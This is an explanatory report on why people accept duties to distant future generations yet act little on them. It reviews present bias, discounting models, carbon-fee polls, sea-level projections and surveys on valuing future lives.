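# Present bias, short-termism and the motivation to act for the distant future

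## What is the motivation problem about the distant future?

The motivation problem, which arises in every branch of ethics, is the gap between accepting a moral rule and acting on it. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?* (2006) that nearly everyone accepts duties to future generations but few people do much about them, which makes the gap wider than for other duties. In this report, the distant future begins after everyone now alive and their grandchildren have died. Economists who study the gap have mostly written about impatience, psychologists about concern that fades with distance, political scientists about elections, and philosophers about what moves people from accepting a duty to acting on it.

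Sea-level rise is a useful case because oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly. *Multi-century global and regional sea-level rise commitments from cumulative greenhouse gas* (Nauels, Nicholls and colleagues, 2025) uses a climate model to project the sea level in 2300 if all greenhouse gas emissions drop to zero at a chosen date, which isolates the rise already locked in by emissions before that date. Emissions up to 2020 account for about 0.3 metres. Under roughly today's policies, emissions from 2020 to 2050 would add another 0.3 metres, and emissions from 2020 to 2090 would add 0.8. Very stringent cuts would avoid about 0.6 of those 0.8 metres, though the likely range is 0.4 to 1.1 because ice sheets are hard to model. Neither the people now deciding about emissions nor their grandchildren will be alive in 2300.

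The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication surveyed 1,068 American adults in April 2026 for *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). In the survey, 68% thought global warming would do future generations a moderate amount or a great deal of harm, but only 45% expected that much harm to themselves. Two-thirds were at least somewhat worried about global warming.

However, many Americans oppose paying even a small fee on carbon. In September 2025 AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC, asked Americans about a law that would put a fee on carbon and raise their household's energy costs. Each respondent saw one monthly cost, chosen at random from six amounts between $1 and $100. At $1 a month, 38% supported the law, 40% opposed it and 22% neither supported nor opposed it. Support was 30% at $10 and 22% at $100. Four years earlier,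 52% had supported the $1 fee, according to AP-NORC's summary of the results.

The poll doesn't show that most Americans care nothing for posterity. Many of them want someone else to pay: 56% supported a tax on companies' carbon emissions, and only 31% thought individuals bore a great deal or a lot of responsibility for dealing with climate change. About a quarter did not say that climate change was happening. The average sum people would pay is also not trivial. The University of Chicago's energy institute, which funds the poll, reports in EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* that the average American in 2026 would pay about $29 a month, the lowest figure in a decade after inflation. A willing minority can account for most of an average like that, since 22% of people paying $100 each would contribute $22 to it. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When the Napolitan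 News Service (2026) asked registered voters what they would pay in a year, 38% answered nothing and another 31% chose $50 or $100. A carbon fee would protect people living now as well as those of 2300, so even these answers are a rough guide to what anyone would do for the distant future alone. The polls show a gap between the concern people express and the cost they accept, but they don't establish its cause.

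### Three claims that sound alike

One common explanation is that people want benefits now. Economists call giving an outcome less weight the later it comes discounting. The discount factor, written δ, is the share of its weight that an outcome keeps for each extra year of delay. At a factor of 0.99, an outcome a century away keeps about 37% of its weight, and at 0.97 only 5%. Some reasons for discounting are unrelated to impatience, such as the chance that the outcome will never arrive or that the people who receive it will be richer and need it less. Pure time preference is discounting an outcome only because it is later. Present bias, written β, is an extra weight on what happens now over everything later. All of this occurs within a single life, and it is why people put off going to the dentist.

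Another explanation is intergenerational discounting, which means giving less weight to the lives or welfare of people born later. Impatience and intergenerational discounting can each occur without the other. A woman who has saved for her pension since her twenties may not care about the people living on her street in 2300. A man who has repeatedly failed to quit smoking may still believe that a death in 2300 matters as much as a death today. In *Numbing Toward Future Generations*, Vicente and Rodríguez Nuesch (2024) treat the pull of immediate rewards and the difficulty of feeling for future people as separate causes of neglect.

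The motivation problem is that people accept that they have duties to future generations but do not act on them. Beliefs do seem to make some difference. Reviewing earlier work, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) report in *Personal and Other-Oriented Future Concerns* that people who think well-being matters equally whenever someone lives also tend to show more concern for future generations and more generosity. This belief is close to longtermism, the view that one of the most important moral tasks today is to make the long-term future go better. But according to the paper, the bias towards the present remains pronounced.

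The word short-termism covers all three. It means choices by people or organisations that favour near-term results despite larger losses later, whatever the cause. Because the word only describes a pattern, blaming short-termism for a crumbling sea wall doesn't explain why the wall was neglected.

The distinctions matter because each explanation calls for a different remedy. An argument might change the mind of someone who thinks people in 2300 count for less, but someone who already agrees that they count equally has no such belief to change. An impatient person may need a way to commit in advance. Some obstacles fit none of the three explanations. The psychology paper *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* lists two: people estimate the likelihood of dangers poorly, and they put present problems that are certain ahead of future ones that are uncertain. A voter who simply doubts that the flood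 will come needs better information, not moral reasons.

The three look much the same from people's behaviour. If someone will pay $5 to prevent a harm next year and five cents to prevent the same harm in 2300, an economist can calculate a discount rate from the two amounts. But the rate doesn't show whether the person thinks the later harm matters less, or thinks it matters just as much and is less moved by it. Birnbacher favours the second explanation, in which the person sees the true size of the future loss but is less motivated by it. If he is right, much of what economists record as discounting is the motivation problem. To find out, researchers have to ask people separately for their moral judgements and compare the answers with what the same people do.

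### An old principle and a newer problem

Henry Sidgwick (1907) made the case for equal concern for present and future people in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. He held that, from a universal point of view, the date at which a person exists cannot affect the value of that person's happiness. His principle rules out pure time preference and permits discounting only for uncertainty, since people can be less sure how their actions will affect later generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) places the book at the culmination of the classical utilitarian tradition.

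Most people now readily accept the general principle that future people matter morally. As Birnbacher points out, anyone who accepts a rule against harming others will hardly object to counting future people among them. Accepting the principle doesn't require being a utilitarian or even believing in duties to all humanity, since moral traditions that centre on a nation or a faith usually include its future members too. In a survey of Vermont residents published in 1999, Minteer and Manning asked why nature deserved protection, and its importance to future generations was among the three reasons that people chose most often and rated most highly.

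In a 1982 paper with "the motivation problem" in its title, the philosopher Norman Care asked what would move the members of a free society to make serious sacrifices for later generations, and he was pessimistic about the answer. Birnbacher, who regards the paper as pioneering, noted in 2006 that the term "motivation problem" was still not well established.

### From rule to action

Birnbacher divides the path from a rule to an act into four steps: acceptance, adoption, application and action. To see how they differ, suppose that Ruth's gas boiler has broken. She can buy another, or spend much more on an electric heat pump that will cause lower emissions.

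Ruth accepts the rule if she judges it right that nobody should harm other people merely because those people will live later. She adopts it if she also makes it a principle for her own conduct and part of how she sees herself. Many people accept the rule without adopting it.

Next Ruth has to apply the rule, which means noticing that it is relevant to her broken boiler. This is hard because the rule is about harm, and nothing in her kitchen looks harmful. She has to connect the gas she burns with warming, warming with melting ice, and melting ice with a coastline three centuries away. Birnbacher cites a 2001 survey in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in which 50% of people saw a high or very high potential for catastrophe in climate change, but only 11% linked responsibility for it with their own way of living. Self-interest makes the step harder still. Psychologists call the discomfort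 of acting against one's own beliefs cognitive dissonance, and one way to relieve it is to misread the situation. If money is tight, Ruth may convince herself that heating is the government's responsibility.

The last step is action, in which Ruth orders the heat pump and pays for it. When a rule requires a series of acts, a person also has to settle on a plan and keep to it.

Birnbacher admits that people don't fit this scheme neatly. If Ruth buys the gas boiler, an observer will struggle to tell whether her will failed, whether she didn't see that the rule applied, or whether she had only ever professed the rule. The philosopher R. M. Hare took a stricter view, that someone who keeps breaking a rule has not accepted it, whatever they say. This is a reason to be wary of opinion polls, which record only what people say. A respondent who says that future generations matter has asserted a rule,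 but the interviewer can't know whether they have even accepted it.

Ruth could also buy the heat pump for different reasons, which Birnbacher sorts into three kinds. Her motive is moral if she buys it because she thinks it is her duty. It is quasi-moral if she acts from love, compassion, solidarity or generosity, for instance because she can't bear the thought of a family being flooded out of its house. Such feelings often lead to the same act as duty does, but they don't depend on a moral theory. Her motive is non-moral if she buys it for some other reason that happens to help, such as wanting her neighbours' good opinion, wanting a lower bill or liking the technology. Most real purchases mix these motives. Any of the three kinds can also be indirect, meaning that Ruth aims at something near, such as her daughter's future, and benefits distant people as a side effect.

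The sorting matters because, in Birnbacher's judgement, moral motives are usually too weak to produce action unless other motives support them. Among neighbours, sympathy, gratitude and the fear of an argument usually support the duty not to flood the flat below. Ruth knows no one in 2300 to sympathise with, and the people living then cannot complain to her.

### What would count as success

Moral argument alone means giving people reasons of duty, justice or impartial concern for future people, without appealing to self-interest, affection or incentives. A campaigner who tells Ruth that people in 2300 have as strong a claim to a dry home as her neighbours do is using moral argument alone. If the campaigner also mentions Ruth's daughter or a government grant, the campaigner is appealing to affection or incentives too, and if Ruth then buys the heat pump, the purchase can't be attributed to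 the moral argument alone.

Such an argument could succeed in three ways, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. It might change people's beliefs, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire. It might change their behavior, which is better measured by the money or time they give up. Or it might help bring about a lasting policy.

When researchers compare people who have heard an argument with people who have not, they usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Suppose people rate their concern for future generations from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If those who heard the argument average 54 and the rest average 50, d is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who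 heard the argument would score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the argument had no effect. Such a change in opinion is real, but it might not lead anyone to spend money on future generations.

Sustaining a policy is the hardest test of motivation, and limiting sea-level rise depends on it. Preventing the 0.6 metres of rise that Nauels and colleagues judge avoidable would require stringent emissions cuts that hold until 2090, through some sixteen American presidential terms. Each government would have to continue the cuts with no assurance that the next would do the same. Canada's experience is discouraging. It taxed carbon and returned most of the money to households as rebates, and the news site Heatmap cites official estimates that middle-income households in Ontario came out $117 ahead on average in a single year. The tax still lost support, and in 2025 the government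 stopped charging it to consumers.

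## How much does present bias explain?

Present bias explains why people put off sacrifices they have already decided to make. It explains much less about why they care little about the year 2300, and economists' discounting formulas show why.

### The formulas

Each formula gives the weight that a person puts today on a benefit t years away, where the same benefit today has a weight of 1. Exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, needs only the discount factor:

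weight = δ^t

Because δ is the same every year, the relative weight someone gives two dates depends only on the gap between them. A man who would rather have $110 in 2031 than $100 in 2030 will still choose to wait when 2030 arrives, unless he has learned something new. Exponential discounters can be extremely impatient, but they don't change their plans just because time has passed.

Hyperbolic discounting, in the version that James Mazur introduced in 1987, uses a constant k instead:

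weight = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is still the default in *TestBED* (2026), a software toolkit for designing experiments. The weight falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. If k is 0.03, it drops by about 3% in the first year but by only about 0.75% a year a century from now. *Theory as data compression* (2026), a comparison of how flexible economic models are, uses the usual name for this pattern, decreasing impatience. It makes people change their minds. With k at 0.12, a man looking ahead from 2026 prefers $110 in 2031 to $100 in 2030, but when 2030 comes he takes the $100.

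Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called the β-δ model, puts the whole change of pace into a single step:

weight = 1 today, and β × δ^t at every later date

The formula multiplies the value of everything that isn't happening now by the same factor, β, and discounts exponentially from then on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used it in 1968 to model successive generations. Their β described how far each generation favoured itself over all later ones, which is intergenerational discounting. In 1997 David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* applied the formula to one consumer at different moments, where β measures present bias. Almost all measurements of β since then come from people's choices about their own lives.

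### The job that always waits until tomorrow

Laibson (2018) teaches the model with δ set to 1, so that any discounting comes from β. Suppose Ruth, who has δ = 1 and β = 0.75, is thinking of insulating her loft. The work will take 10 units of money and bother on the day and bring 12 units of comfort and savings later.

If she does it today, the sum is −10 + 0.75 × 12 = −1.

If she plans it for tomorrow, the sum is 0.75 × (−10 + 12) = +1.5.

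So Ruth sincerely decides to insulate the loft tomorrow. From today's point of view, the cost and the benefit are both in the future, so both shrink by a quarter. But when tomorrow arrives, the cost is immediate and counts in full, the sum is back to −1, and she makes the same plan for the day after, though her values haven't changed. An exponential discounter with δ = 1 would value the job at +2 on any day and do it immediately.

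If Ruth sees this coming, she has a reason to bind herself, for instance by paying the installer a deposit she will lose if she cancels. Laibson's 1997 paper is about savers in this position, who put money into assets that take time to sell, which protects it from their own later choices.

Present bias makes Ruth put off the job only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks by a fairly small margin. If the insulation were worth 14 units to her, today's sum would be −10 + 10.5 and she would do it at once. With β at 0.75 she puts off jobs whose benefit lies between 10 and about 13.3, and with β at 0.94 the range is only 10 to 10.6.

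### A hundred years away

The formulas part company over long periods. The table gives the weight that each leaves on a future benefit.

| Formula | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.048 | about 6 × 10^-14 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| Present bias only, β = 0.75, δ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

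Present bias reduces the value of a benefit by the same 25% whether it arrives next year or in a thousand years. Someone with this bias and no other reason to discount would pay up to 75 cents today to spare a stranger in the year 3026 a harm worth a dollar, which is far more generous than most people are.

Present bias can't explain why someone would pay $5 to prevent a harm next year but only five cents to prevent the same harm in 2300. Both harms lie in the future, so the present-bias factor β multiplies both amounts and cancels out. The annual discount factor δ would have to be about 0.983 to produce the hundredfold drop, whatever the reason for that discounting.

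The hyperbola in the table leaves five times as much weight at 100 years as the exponential curve that starts at the same rate, although people often blame hyperbolic discounting for neglect of the distant future. How much weight the hyperbola leaves depends on k. *TestBED* starts by assuming that a typical participant has a k of about 0.014 a day, which means taking $70 now over $100 in a month. With that k, the hyperbola leaves only 0.2% of the weight at 100 years. Experiments that last a few weeks are a poor basis for estimating the far end of any of these curves.

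Present bias can still do great harm to the distant future, because delay accumulates. Imagine a country whose voters truly want to protect the coastlines of 2300 and who resolve each year to start cutting emissions the year after. On the projections by Nauels and colleagues, thirty years of that, from 2020 to 2050, commits the world to about another 0.3 metres of sea-level rise. (A group that decides by vote can also behave like this when none of its members is present-biased.)

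### How large is β?

To measure β, researchers usually ask people to choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, then find the β and δ that best fit the choices. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies. For money, it estimates β at 0.938 (95% CI 0.905 to 0.972), so a payment loses about 6% of its weight just by not being immediate. For other rewards, the estimate is 0.750 (95% CI 0.643 to 0.857). The β for real effort falls between those for money and for rewards that people consume.

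The most likely reason for the gap between money and other rewards is that people don't always use money when they receive it. Someone who gets $50 today may not spend it until next month, so a week's delay makes little difference to them, but a week's delay to a meal means going without it for that week. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, also found that the type of reward was the main source of differences between studies, though it mattered less after they corrected for selective reporting.

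Selective reporting means that researchers are more likely to write up results that show present bias than results that don't, which makes the average look more biased than people are. Cheung and colleagues found signs of it for money but not for other rewards, and the 0.938 is the figure after correction. An earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), covered 62 papers, and its average for money was 0.82 before correction and 0.87 after it. Its average for other rewards was 0.66, but that came from only 13 estimates. Both averages have since moved closer to 1, which means no bias, as more studies have been added. Individual estimates also varied a good deal. In the 2021 data, 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% showed no significant bias either way, and 7% showed a bias towards the future.

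These numbers are too small to explain why 40% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll opposed paying even $1 a month as a carbon fee. Present bias could turn someone against a $1 fee only if they valued its benefits at slightly more than $1. With β at 0.94, they would have to value them at between $1 and $1.06 a month, and with β at 0.75, between $1 and $1.33. Most opponents must therefore have had some other reason, such as distrust, disbelief in climate change or a low estimate of what the fee would achieve.

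### Mistakes that look like impatience

Some of what economists have measured as impatience may instead reflect the difficulty of calculating discounted values. To value $50 due in twelve months, an exponential discounter has to shrink it by the same percentage twelve times, which few people can do in their heads. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) suspected that people settle for a rough figure that doesn't respond enough to the length of the delay. Such a figure would be too low for short delays and too high for long ones, so people's discounting would look hyperbolic.

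They tested the idea by comparing choices about delayed payments with a similar task that involved no delay. In the first task, 500 online participants chose between a hypothetical payment of $40 to $52 at a later date, up to seven years away, and a range of smaller payments sooner. In the second, which the researchers called an atemporal mirror, participants said how much they valued an immediate payment of, for example, $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time. The right answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or about $30.64, and a wrong answer could cost participants money because the researchers paid some of them according to their choices. Neither impatience nor temptation can affect the answer in a mirror task because nobody has to wait.

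The sums in the mirrors would all arrive at once, but participants still made the hyperbolic mistake of undervaluing sums that had shrunk a few times and overvaluing sums that had shrunk many times. With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of waiting. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve shrinkings, 86% as fast. People who made larger errors in the mirrors also tended to choose differently about delays, with a correlation of 0.34, which is high for this kind of research. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ model to the mirror answers, they got a β of 0.85, which most economists would read as clear present bias.

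The researchers also ran two tests without mirrors. In one, they asked 645 other participants how sure they were of their valuations and gave them some questions twice. When people were sure of their decisions and answered consistently, those decisions showed only about a tenth as much decreasing impatience as the rest. In the other, they wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic expressions, so that $40 became $(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12, and limited each answer to 25 seconds. People became less sure of their answers, and their choices became more hyperbolic.

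When Oprea used a method similar to mirror tasks to study choices about risk, Banki, Simonsohn and two co-authors objected on the research blog Data Colada that 75% of participants had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and that the result disappeared at the median among the rest. Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result held at the mean among the participants who had made no mistakes. Although this dispute is about an experiment on risk, it's a reason to put more trust in the evidence on time that doesn't come from mirror tasks.

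Enke and colleagues did find some real present bias. In their cleanest test, they delayed both payments by the same four to six months, which left the gap between them unchanged and the sum equally hard. If people have a special attachment to now, they should become more patient when neither payment is immediate, and they did. The yearly discount rate implied by their choices fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, both for hypothetical money and for real food-delivery vouchers. In the mirrors it rose by nearly 4 points, so arithmetic errors can't be the source. This present bias was much smaller than the one economists infer from the shape of the whole curve.

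The result suggests that the hyperbola's high weight of 0.25 at a hundred years may overstate people's concern for the future. If people overvalue sums that have shrunk many times, some of the weight they seem to give distant dates comes from failing to do the arithmetic rather than from concern. Difficulty can also lead people to give the future less weight. *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance* (Yamamura and Ohtake, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Tiezzi and Xiao in which participants gave less support to a tax on harmful activity when the harm came later. Most of the drop came from people finding the decision more complicated, and clear information about the trade-off removed it.

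### Choosing for someone else

Ruth benefits from her own insulation, but people who act for the year 2300 are acting for strangers. Yamamura and Ohtake report that people are present-biased when they choose for themselves but not when they choose for others, citing two papers. The result about present bias comes from an experiment in Kölle and Wenner's *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* (2021, published in a journal in 2023). The other paper, *Interpersonal discounting* by Rong, Grijalva and colleagues (2019), is a laboratory study of how people trade their own payments against other people's at different dates. It found that discount rates change when someone else's payment is involved.

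The researchers brought 240 people to a laboratory in Cologne once a week for three weeks. Participants did deliberately dull work, turning strings of eight letters into three-digit numbers, which took about 37 seconds a string. In week 1 they divided this work between week 2 and week 3 at various exchange rates. For example, one string in week 3 might replace half a string in week 2, or two strings. In week 2, when that week's share of the work was due immediately, they made the same choices again without being reminded of their earlier ones. The researchers picked one decision at random and made participants do the work it called for, so every choice could count.

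When people divided up their own work, the amount they gave to week 2 fell from 23.85 strings to 22.73 once week 2 had arrived, which corresponds to a β of about 0.91. When they divided up another participant's work, the amount fell from 23.35 to 23.05, and β was about 0.97, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. People may wrongly expect others to stick to their plans, or they may know that others won't and overrule them for their own good. Kölle and Wenner lean towards the second explanation, because an earlier study found that people predict others' present bias quite well.

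The experiment suggests that present bias shouldn't affect someone who chooses purely on behalf of future people, such as a trustee dividing a fund between the residents of 2100 and those of 2300. Climate policy is harder because the person choosing also pays. But if the loft's 12 units of benefit went to a stranger whom Ruth cared about as much as herself, and her β for the stranger was 0.97, today's sum would be −10 + 0.97 × 12 = +1.64, and she would do the work. If she didn't, it would have to be because she gave the stranger less weight.

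Kölle and Wenner also had participants divide work between themselves and someone else. Since people were more present-biased about their own work than about the other person's, the theory predicted that they would plan to be generous and then turn selfish when the work was due. An early version of the paper, from 2018, reported this effect, but it was not significant after Kölle and Wenner added a preregistered replication with 130 new participants. In the case most like climate policy, the chooser worked immediately and the other person worked a week later. The chooser's own share fell from 15.64 strings when planned in advance to 15.11 when the work was due, a difference within the range of chance.

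Many participants were selfish. When both people had to work at once and the exchange was one for one, 32% left all the work to the other person, and the rest took on only 36% of it. Even so, Kölle and Wenner suggest that there might be wide support for policies that require sacrifices now and help society later, since people seem to attend to the generous act and not to its date. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it tested a delay of only one week between people who used the same laboratory.

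Other studies find that people are more patient on behalf of others. In an experiment by Howard (2013), participants discounted donations to charity less steeply than payments to themselves. *The less you Discount, the more it shows you really care* (Rong, Gnagey and Grijalva, 2018) found a similar difference among 94 couples who lived together. According to Weber State University's *WSU Economists Find Generosity on Behalf of Others*, people were more willing to save for someone else's benefit than for their own, and Gnagey concluded that long-term policies should appeal to concern for others. However, it is easy to be patient for a spouse, and the money arrived within both partners' lifetimes.

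It matters more whether the costs are delayed along with the benefits. In a group experiment by Kölle and Lauer (2018), people contributed as much to a shared pot as before when their costs and the group's benefits were delayed by the same amount of time. Cooperation falls when only the benefits are delayed, as with emissions cuts. Yamamura and Ohtake cite a 2024 paper in which Kölle and Lauer found that this happened because participants were impatient, expected less effort from others, and became less willing to match the effort they expected.

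Yamamura and Ohtake's own survey, of about 12,000 people in Japan, raises a doubt about what questions on impatience measure. They asked how much money people would need in a month to give up 10,000 yen today, and the average answer was about 11,700. They also asked how much consumption tax people would accept in two situations. In one, each extra point of tax now would take a point off a rate otherwise due to reach 40% in thirty years. In the other, the tax would go immediately to much poorer people. Impatient people accepted less tax in both situations, and the link was stronger for the immediate transfer, where a dislike of waiting should make no difference. Compared with someone who wanted no premium for waiting, a person who asked for the average premium accepted roughly 0.8 points less tax to ease the burden in thirty years, and 1.3 points less to help the poor now.

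The survey can't show cause and effect, and a single question about one month can't separate β from δ. Still, the people who wanted their 10,000 yen today were also less willing to help poorer people today, which impatience alone would not explain.

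## Do people value future generations less?

Whether people value future generations less depends a good deal on how researchers ask. Most Americans, when choosing between saving lives now and saving lives in a hundred years, would forgo saving one life now only if it meant saving a great many later. Most people in Britain do not favour their own generation when asked to weigh it against their grandchildren's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions make people think of different things, and because grandchildren are much closer to us than people living in 2300.

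### Forty-five lives for one

The best-known evidence comes from telephone surveys of 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991, described in Cropper, Aydede and Portney's *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). Interviewers told people that, without new controls, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years' time. They then asked people to choose between two programmes, because the government could afford only one. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. In most of the surveys, anyone who chose A then heard a version in which B saved more people, and anyone who chose B heard one in which it saved fewer. Other respondents were given delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

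The median respondent valued one life today as much as six lives 25 years from now, or 45 lives 100 years from now.

To turn the 25-year answer into an annual rate, start with the weight of a single future life. If six of them equal one present life, each keeps 1/6 of its weight, or about 0.167. With exponential discounting,

δ^25 = 0.167, so δ = 0.167^(1/25) = 0.931

A life therefore loses about 6.9% of its weight for each year of delay. Economists usually quote the equivalent interest rate, which is 1/0.931 − 1, or 7.4%. The same calculation for 45 lives at 100 years gives a δ of 0.963 and a rate of 3.9%.

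The discount rate falls as the delay grows, just as it does for money. Over five years it was about 17%, with the median respondent valuing 2.3 lives saved then the same as one saved today. After that, the weight given to a life declined much more slowly. Respondents disagreed widely. 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in 100 years, while at every delay about 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

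Many respondents may have chosen the present programme for reasons other than the worth of the lives. Cropper and colleagues asked people in the Washington area who always chose it to explain why. About 31% expected technology to provide other ways of saving people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Both groups doubted that Programme B would make the promised difference. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, the closest of these answers to a plain preference for the present.

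Doubt about the outcome could by itself produce the median answer. Suppose a respondent values a life in 25 years as much as a life today, but thinks the government has a one in six chance of delivering what it promises that far ahead. She will want six future lives for one present life, and an economist will record a discount rate of 7.4% a year. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) studied the role of perceived certainty in intergenerational discounting, and they advise decision-makers to make people more certain about what actions for the future will achieve.

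Cropper and colleagues also found that people who always preferred $10,000 today to a larger sum later discounted future lives more steeply than others. Over five years, the median discount rates were similar, at 20% for money and 17% for lives. People who are impatient about money may also be impatient when making choices about strangers, or some people may distrust any promise about the future.

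### Asking about generations

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, put different versions of such questions to 401 people and found that the answers varied widely. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for the present generation. In one version, described by Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, respondents could save 300 lives in their own generation, or 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations, and 80% chose to spread the lives evenly.

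The two kinds of question lead people to consider different things. When the lives would be saved a century from now, respondents may doubt that the programme will still be working, or hope that medicine will have solved the problem by then. They also learn nothing about who the victims are. When the lives are divided among generations, all the numbers look equally certain, so respondents doubt less and think more about fairness and family. Frederick's version also fixed the total at 300, so nobody had to decide how many future lives outweigh a present one.

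Graham and colleagues used this approach with a much larger group, nearly 10,000 adults whom Britain's national statistics office interviewed face to face between 2013 and 2015. Respondents chose one of three government policies that would cost the same and run for 30 years. Some respondents chose among policies that would save lives, and others among policies that would prevent disastrous floods. The first version of each question included a policy that treated the three generations equally. Graham and colleagues worried that people might pick it just because it looked fair, so in the second version they replaced it with one whose benefits grew from each generation to the next.

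In the table, 3–2–1 means 3 million lives saved (or 300 floods prevented) in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's.

| Policy | Lives, first version | Lives, second version | Floods, first version | Floods, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2–1 | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| 2–2–2 | 54% | not offered | 40% | not offered |
| 1–2–3 | not offered | 51% | not offered | 40% |
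| 0–3–3 | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Every policy adds up to six, so anyone who gives later generations even slightly less weight should choose 3–2–1. At most a third did, which is strong evidence against the idea that nearly everyone discounts their children's and grandchildren's generations.

The rest don't necessarily weigh the generations equally or favour the future. Someone who gives each generation a little more weight than the one before should choose 0–3–3, which does the most for the later two. Someone who weighs them equally has no reason to prefer any policy. No weighting that rises or falls steadily from one generation to the next makes 1–2–3 the best choice, yet it was the most popular answer wherever it was available. Those who chose it probably wanted every generation to get something and liked the idea of things improving. A discount rate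 can't represent these views about how to share benefits.

Parents' answers show how much the wording matters. In the American surveys, people with children under 18 at home discounted lives saved 25 or more years ahead more steeply than other people did. In Britain, when lives were at stake, people who had never had children were more likely to favour their own generation. A mother asked about deaths now and deaths in 25 years may think of her young son, who will be able to look after himself by then. If she is asked about "your children's generation", he belongs to the future group. Her love for him pushes her towards saving lives now under the first wording and saving future lives under the second.

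The British survey stops at the grandchildren's generation, so it can't show what people think about anyone in 2300.

### How far ahead concern reaches

Psychologists have since asked about much later generations. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) sort people with a questionnaire that members of the same group developed in eight earlier studies of 6,866 Americans. One of its seven statements is that we should always consider future generations as well as the present. In the final version, people rate their agreement from 0 to 100, separately for generations living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now.

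The researchers had to change the format before they could detect any decline in concern by comparing different participants. In an early study, some participants answered first about people 100 years away and others about people 10,000 years away. Their average agreement was almost identical, at 6.10 and 6.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Concern for the far future looked weaker only when participants could compare it with a nearer date. Someone who tells a pollster that people in the year 12000 matter a great deal may be sincere and still rank them well below people in 2126.

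When participants saw all the dates side by side, most people's agreement fell steadily as the dates grew more distant. Between 17% and 23%, depending on the study, gave a high rating at every date. The psychologists call this impartial intergenerational beneficence, meaning high and equal concern for all future generations. The ratings did not have to be exactly equal, since in the later studies someone whose rating fell from 100 to 76 would still have qualified. But most of the group gave ratings near the top throughout, with an average of about 94.

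Law and colleagues then asked how many generations ahead people should consider when making collective decisions, counting 25 years as one generation. Participants without impartial concern answered about nine on average, and those with it about 19. When the question was about governments, the averages were about eight and 14. These figures are probably too high, because the question began with the statement that protecting the world for future generations is a universal value, which makes a low number awkward to give. Among participants without impartial concern, the standard deviation was also about twice the average. Since answers couldn't fall below zero, this means a few very large ones pulled the average up, and the typical participant in that group probably named fewer than nine generations.

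A further study measured concern for each of the next 50 generations on a scale from 0, for no moral concern, to 3, for the highest. People without impartial concern gave the first seven generations an average of at least 1. The result matches a principle associated with the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy of North America, that decisions should take account of the seventh generation to come. The match is less remarkable than it sounds, since the eighth generation scored 0.92, only just under the line. The curve slopes gently past the seventh generation, and a different cut-off would have produced a different number. Those with impartial concern still gave the fiftieth generation 1.22. (The scores rose after participants did a short exercise with moral arguments in it.)

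When asked to divide 100 points of moral concern among generations, people gave more than half to the generation now alive and shared the rest among all later ones. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, which covers 15 studies, reports that people gave future generations less moral concern than they gave present-day groups that already receive little, such as human outgroups. This was true even of people with impartial concern.

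Law and colleagues found that people felt some obligation to about twice as many future generations as they felt concern for. If so, many people accept a duty to strangers whose fate doesn't move them much.

Surveys by legal scholars seem to show much stronger support. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Martínez and Winter argue that both experts and the public think the law should protect the long-term future much more than it does. One of their surveys covered more than 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world, and another covered more than 1,000 American adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their legal system protected various groups, and how much it should. According to their summary in Verfassungsblog, *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), the level of protection participants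 wanted for people in the far future was two and a half to three times the level they thought existed, and roughly equal to the level they thought living people already had. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers.

Nearly 75% of the academics also agreed that the law can feasibly and predictably influence the world at least 100 years ahead, and 41% agreed for at least 1,000 years. So doubt that anything can be done, which strongly affected the pollution surveys, doesn't explain why these experts' legal systems do so little.

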